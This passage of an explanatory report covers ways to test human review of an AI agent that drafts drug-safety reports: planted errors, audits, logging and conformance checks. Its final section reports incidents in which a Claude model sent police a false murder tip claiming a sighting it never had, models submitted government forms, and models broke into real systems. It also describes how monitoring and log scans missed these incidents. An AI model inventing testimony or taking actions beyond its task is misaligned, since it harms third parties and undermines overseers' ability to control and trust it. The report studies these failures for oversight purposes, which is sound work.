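A company can run a similar test on its own reviewers. An expert first checks a set of recent cases against their sources and corrects them. The expert then puts one error into each, preferably modelled on a mistake that the agent has really made. The edit has to be consistent throughout the case, or reviewers will catch a contradiction that the agent would not have produced. For the woman with liver failure, the four kinds of error could look like this:

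| Kind of error | What the expert changes | What has to be consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | The patient's age becomes 77 instead of 71 | The narrative and the data fields both give 77 |
| Skipped step | The duplicate search disappears from the trace | The report still states that there are no duplicates |
| Omission that leaves no mark | The paracetamol disappears from the narrative | The list of medicines omits it too, but the record of the daughter's call still mentions it |
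| Wrong assumption | The clock starts on 9 March | The due date becomes 24 March wherever it appears |

Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The altered cases should appear in the normal queue and on the normal screen. They should also be rare. If 2% of real cases contain an error and the company adds errors to another 10%, reviewers will see errors six times as often as usual and may check more carefully. One planted error in every 50 cases is a reasonable compromise. A department that handles 1,000 reports a month would then collect 60 results in three months.

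The test must not interfere with real reporting. The genuine version of each case should go to a different reviewer so that it meets its deadline. Software should stop the altered copy from leaving the company, whatever the first reviewer decides. The company should also label the copy as a test in a record that the first reviewer cannot see, in case an inspector finds the copy later.

A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. If she returns the case because of a misspelt street name and doesn't mention the missing paracetamol, she has missed the error. The false rejection rate is the share of expert-checked cases without a planted error that reviewers return.

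Hospitals already use planted errors in training. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared and gave a dose of an opioid in a setting with eight deliberate hazards. The median participant identified or avoided six, but only 55% noticed the documented allergy, 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record. Physicians were more likely to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. An overall score would not show these differences. People in a simulation also probably look harder than they do on an ordinary shift.

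### What 60 planted errors can show

If the company's reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. A test of this size can distinguish a good checkpoint from a useless one, but it can't detect a drop in the rate from 80% to 70%. The results for each kind of error are even less certain.

| Kind of error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
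| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |
| Skipped step | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62–96% |
| Wrong assumption | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42–85% |
| Omission that leaves no mark | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| All | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% |

To measure a catch rate near 50% to within 10 points, the company would need about 100 errors of that kind. It may prefer to plant mostly omissions and wrong assumptions, since software that compares the draft with its source can catch many wrong facts. The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. With 30 wrong facts and only 10 errors of each of the other kinds, the same reviewers would score about 81%, with no improvement in their skill.

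These intervals treat the 60 results as independent. If two reviewers produced all of them, the figures describe those two people and are weak evidence of how another reviewer would perform.

### Auditing approved work

Planted errors can test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, so the company also needs an expert to audit a random sample of approved cases. The expert should work from the source documents without seeing the first reviewer's notes. A sample of suspicious cases would help find errors, but it would not show how often errors get past the reviewer.

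The company cannot rely on complaints for this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, contrast software, where errors surface quickly, with fields such as law, where checking the work takes a qualified practitioner. Adverse reaction reports are more like legal work, and nobody outside the company is likely to report that a narrative omits a painkiller.

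The audit also shows whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose the reviewers reject 60 of 1,000 reports in a month, 50 of them for a genuine error. An expert then audits 188 of the 940 approved reports and finds errors in 10. That suggests about 50 of the approved reports contain errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 27 to 90. The reviewers therefore caught about half of the real errors, and at best about two-thirds. If they caught 75% of the planted errors, those were probably too easy, and the company should write harder ones based on the errors the audit found.

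Even this estimate is probably too favourable, because the auditor also misses errors. The company can plant a few errors in the auditor's sample to see how many the auditor misses.

### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious way to catch more errors is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 75% of errors and their misses are independent, about 6% of errors get past both (0.25 × 0.25).

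Now suppose half of the errors the first reviewer misses are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because neither has seen the record of the daughter's call. Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 250, of which 125 are invisible to both. The second reviewer also misses 250, which are the same 125 and another 125 of the 875 visible errors. She therefore misses one in seven of the visible errors, including about 18 of the 125 that the first reviewer overlooked. In total, about 143 errors get past both reviewers.

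| Overlap between the two reviewers | Errors that pass both, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Independent misses | 63 (6%) |
| Half of the first reviewer's misses are invisible to both | 143 (14%) |
| Both miss exactly the same errors | 250 (25%) |

Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before giving it, but the evidence gives little support for assuming that the two checks are independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, describes practice ranging from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows the expected answer. A signature does not show which took place. Interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary make nurses less likely to follow the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the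 seven items in the double check. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did.

It is unclear whether double checking reduces errors much. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to lower error rates than single checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent, so they may have tested a weak version of the practice. The antimicrobial paper's own results are more favourable, with omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and a 30% lower risk of omission.

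None of these studies measures how often two reviewers miss the same errors, but a company can do so by sending the same planted errors to two reviewers separately. If each misses 15 of 60, they would share about 4 misses if their misses were independent and about 9 in the half-shared case. A result of six would be inconclusive. The company can also look at which errors both reviewers missed. If nearly all are omissions, adding a third reviewer with the same screen won't help much, but giving the second reviewer different material, such as the source documents without the agent's draft, probably will.

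### What to log

An inspector who asks how the company arrived at a report cannot find out by running the agent again, because a language model may produce something different the second time. The company needs a record from the original run. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend that each run record at least the following:

- who or what started it, the task and the system's instructions
- the sources the agent retrieved and its intermediate plans
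- every tool call with its inputs and results, including errors and retries
- each time a safeguard intervened
- the versions of the model and the agent
- the final output, what the human reviewer did, and what happened next

They also recommend logs that show any tampering for higher-risk systems. A drug company should also keep the version of the SOP that was in force when the agent acted, since an inspector needs it to judge whether the agent followed the procedure.

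Besides a name and a time, the entry for the human review should record the exact draft and source documents on the reviewer's screen, which of them she opened, how long she had the case open, and what she changed. If the hospital's email reached the system an hour after she approved the report, the log should show that. An approval after 20 seconds with the source unopened is good evidence that she did not check it, though opening a document does not prove that she read it.

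Burugupalli and colleagues suggest tracking overrides, edits, rejected recommendations and escalations across many runs. A sudden fall in edits after a change of model is a reason to audit more cases, though the reviewers may simply be receiving better drafts.

### Comparing traces with the procedure

Software can compare the trace of every run with the procedure, so the company can have people review only the runs that differ. Process analysts call this conformance checking. The company first turns its SOP into a formal list of permitted sequences, including legitimate branches. Software then finds the permitted sequence closest to each trace and reports any differences.

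Suppose the procedure for an adverse reaction report has eight steps: intake, validity, duplicate search, coding, seriousness, narrative, release by a physician, and submission. One trace contains intake, validity, coding, seriousness, narrative, release, a second narrative, and submission. Comparing the trace with the procedure shows that the duplicate search is missing and that the agent rewrote the narrative after the physician had released it.

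A common score for the match is 1 minus the number of differences divided by the largest number possible. With eight prescribed steps and eight recorded ones, the maximum is 16, so this run's two differences give a score of 87.5% (1 − 2 ÷ 16). Despite this respectable score, the company has submitted a report that it never checked for duplicates and that contains text no physician approved. The company should therefore mark certain steps and orderings as mandatory and treat any breach of them as a failure, whatever the score.

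The software also has to check the inputs to each step, not just the names of the steps, because a duplicate search that covered only accepted reports would still appear in the right place. It should confirm, for example, that the search included closed contacts and that the physician released the same version that the agent submitted.

If a workflow engine already fixes the order of steps, the comparison will find few missing steps and will be most useful for checking the tool calls within each step. If the same deviation appears in hundreds of runs, the company should also consider whether its SOP is wrong.

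### Changes that call for a new test

Burugupalli and colleagues would repeat validation after material changes to models, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use. They would reuse evidence from another evaluation only if its configuration, data and limits were close enough to those of the system being validated. A checkpoint also depends on the reviewers and the screen they use, so the company should repeat validation after material changes to either.

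| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, including an update by its supplier | The agent makes different errors, or writes more convincingly around the old ones | The agent's errors on a fixed set of cases, then the catch rate |
| Prompt | The agent skips a step, or its drafts look different | Traces on the fixed set, and the catch rate if the drafts changed |
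| Tools or data sources | A search returns less, or the agent gains a permission | Tool calls and their inputs, and the risk rating |
| SOP | The agent or the reviewers follow the old rule | Traces against the new procedure, and planted errors based on the new rule |
| Review screen | Reviewers stop looking at something they used to check | The catch rate |
| Reviewers or their workload | They have less experience or less time | The catch rate |

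The company can run the fixed set of cases overnight after any edit to the agent, and repeat the three-month test of reviewers only if the errors or the appearance of the drafts have changed. Until the new results are in, reviewers can check a larger share of cases.

A better model can make the old catch rate misleading. Suppose the new version makes half as many errors, but the ones that disappear are mostly wrong facts. If the remaining errors were split equally between omissions and wrong assumptions, the reviewers' overall catch rate would fall from 75% to 60%, based on their results with the 60 planted errors. The company would still release fewer errors than before, but the number released would fall by less than half.

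### How often designers include a human step

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* gives a rough idea of how many designs contain a checkpoint that could be tested. The researchers analysed 6,003 public n8n workflow templates. They traced the connections from each language model for up to six steps, looking for an action in an outside service, such as sending an email or changing a database.

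| Design | Workflows | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output can reach an outside action through software logic or checks | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Output can reach an outside action with neither software checks nor a person in between | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| A person stands between the output and an outside action | 167 | 2.8% |
| The researchers could not trace a language model step | 372 | 6.2% |

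Of the 4,268 workflows whose output could reach an outside action, 3.9% had a detectable human step. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only explicit signs of approval and would have missed an unusual design. It could also be lower in practice, because they counted a workflow as having a human step if one path included an approval, even if other paths bypassed it.

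The templates include tutorials and demonstrations, but probably not a bank's customer checks, and a company may add an approval step to a template before using it. The study is therefore good evidence of what people copy when they start building, but it tells us little about regulated work. It also can't show whether the reviewers in the 167 workflows catch problems.

Error handling for technical failures was more common. It appeared in 1,829 workflows, but the researchers could link it to a language model in only 684. Most of it consisted of simple settings, such as retrying or continuing after an error, which do not help when the model runs normally but returns a wrong answer.

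One of the templates sends a draft to a person over Slack or email and has separate paths for approval, rejection and no reply. If nobody answers in time, it alerts a manager.

### A false police tip and other late discoveries

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins and "anything destructive", but not form submissions.

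According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The evidence had existed for 72 days before anyone at the company noticed it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached an investigator, but only because the notification email happened to go to spam.

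Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, and rates their real-world impact as minimal. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A stopping point like that is a checkpoint only if software holds the submission.

Anthropic's search order probably explains some of the delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, writes that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and looking for severe incidents before milder ones. That order was sensible, but it meant that a false statement to the police could sit in the logs unread. A drug company that audits only the cases its agent classified as serious would similarly risk missing reports that the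 agent had wrongly classified as non-serious.

The false tip is a single case from a test in which no person approved the model's actions. It shows that an agent can take a harmful action that its instructions don't mention, and that a complete log doesn't help until somebody reads it. It doesn't show how often this happens, and, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic says its new monitoring tool blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but the tool's developers had those cases to work from, so the result is little evidence that the tool would block the next unexpected action.

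An AI-assisted search by Anthropic missed a security incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR, it found a set from runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

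The error was in choosing what to examine, as when a reviewer never sees contacts the agent has closed. An outside request exposed the gap, which is a reason to let an auditor choose the sample occasionally.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Checking a scan against known incidents is good practice and a form of planted-error test. But a scan that catches only a little more than half of such incidents could still find all four, and Anthropic already knew about these when it ran the scan. It could learn more by planting new incidents and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the first filter excluded.
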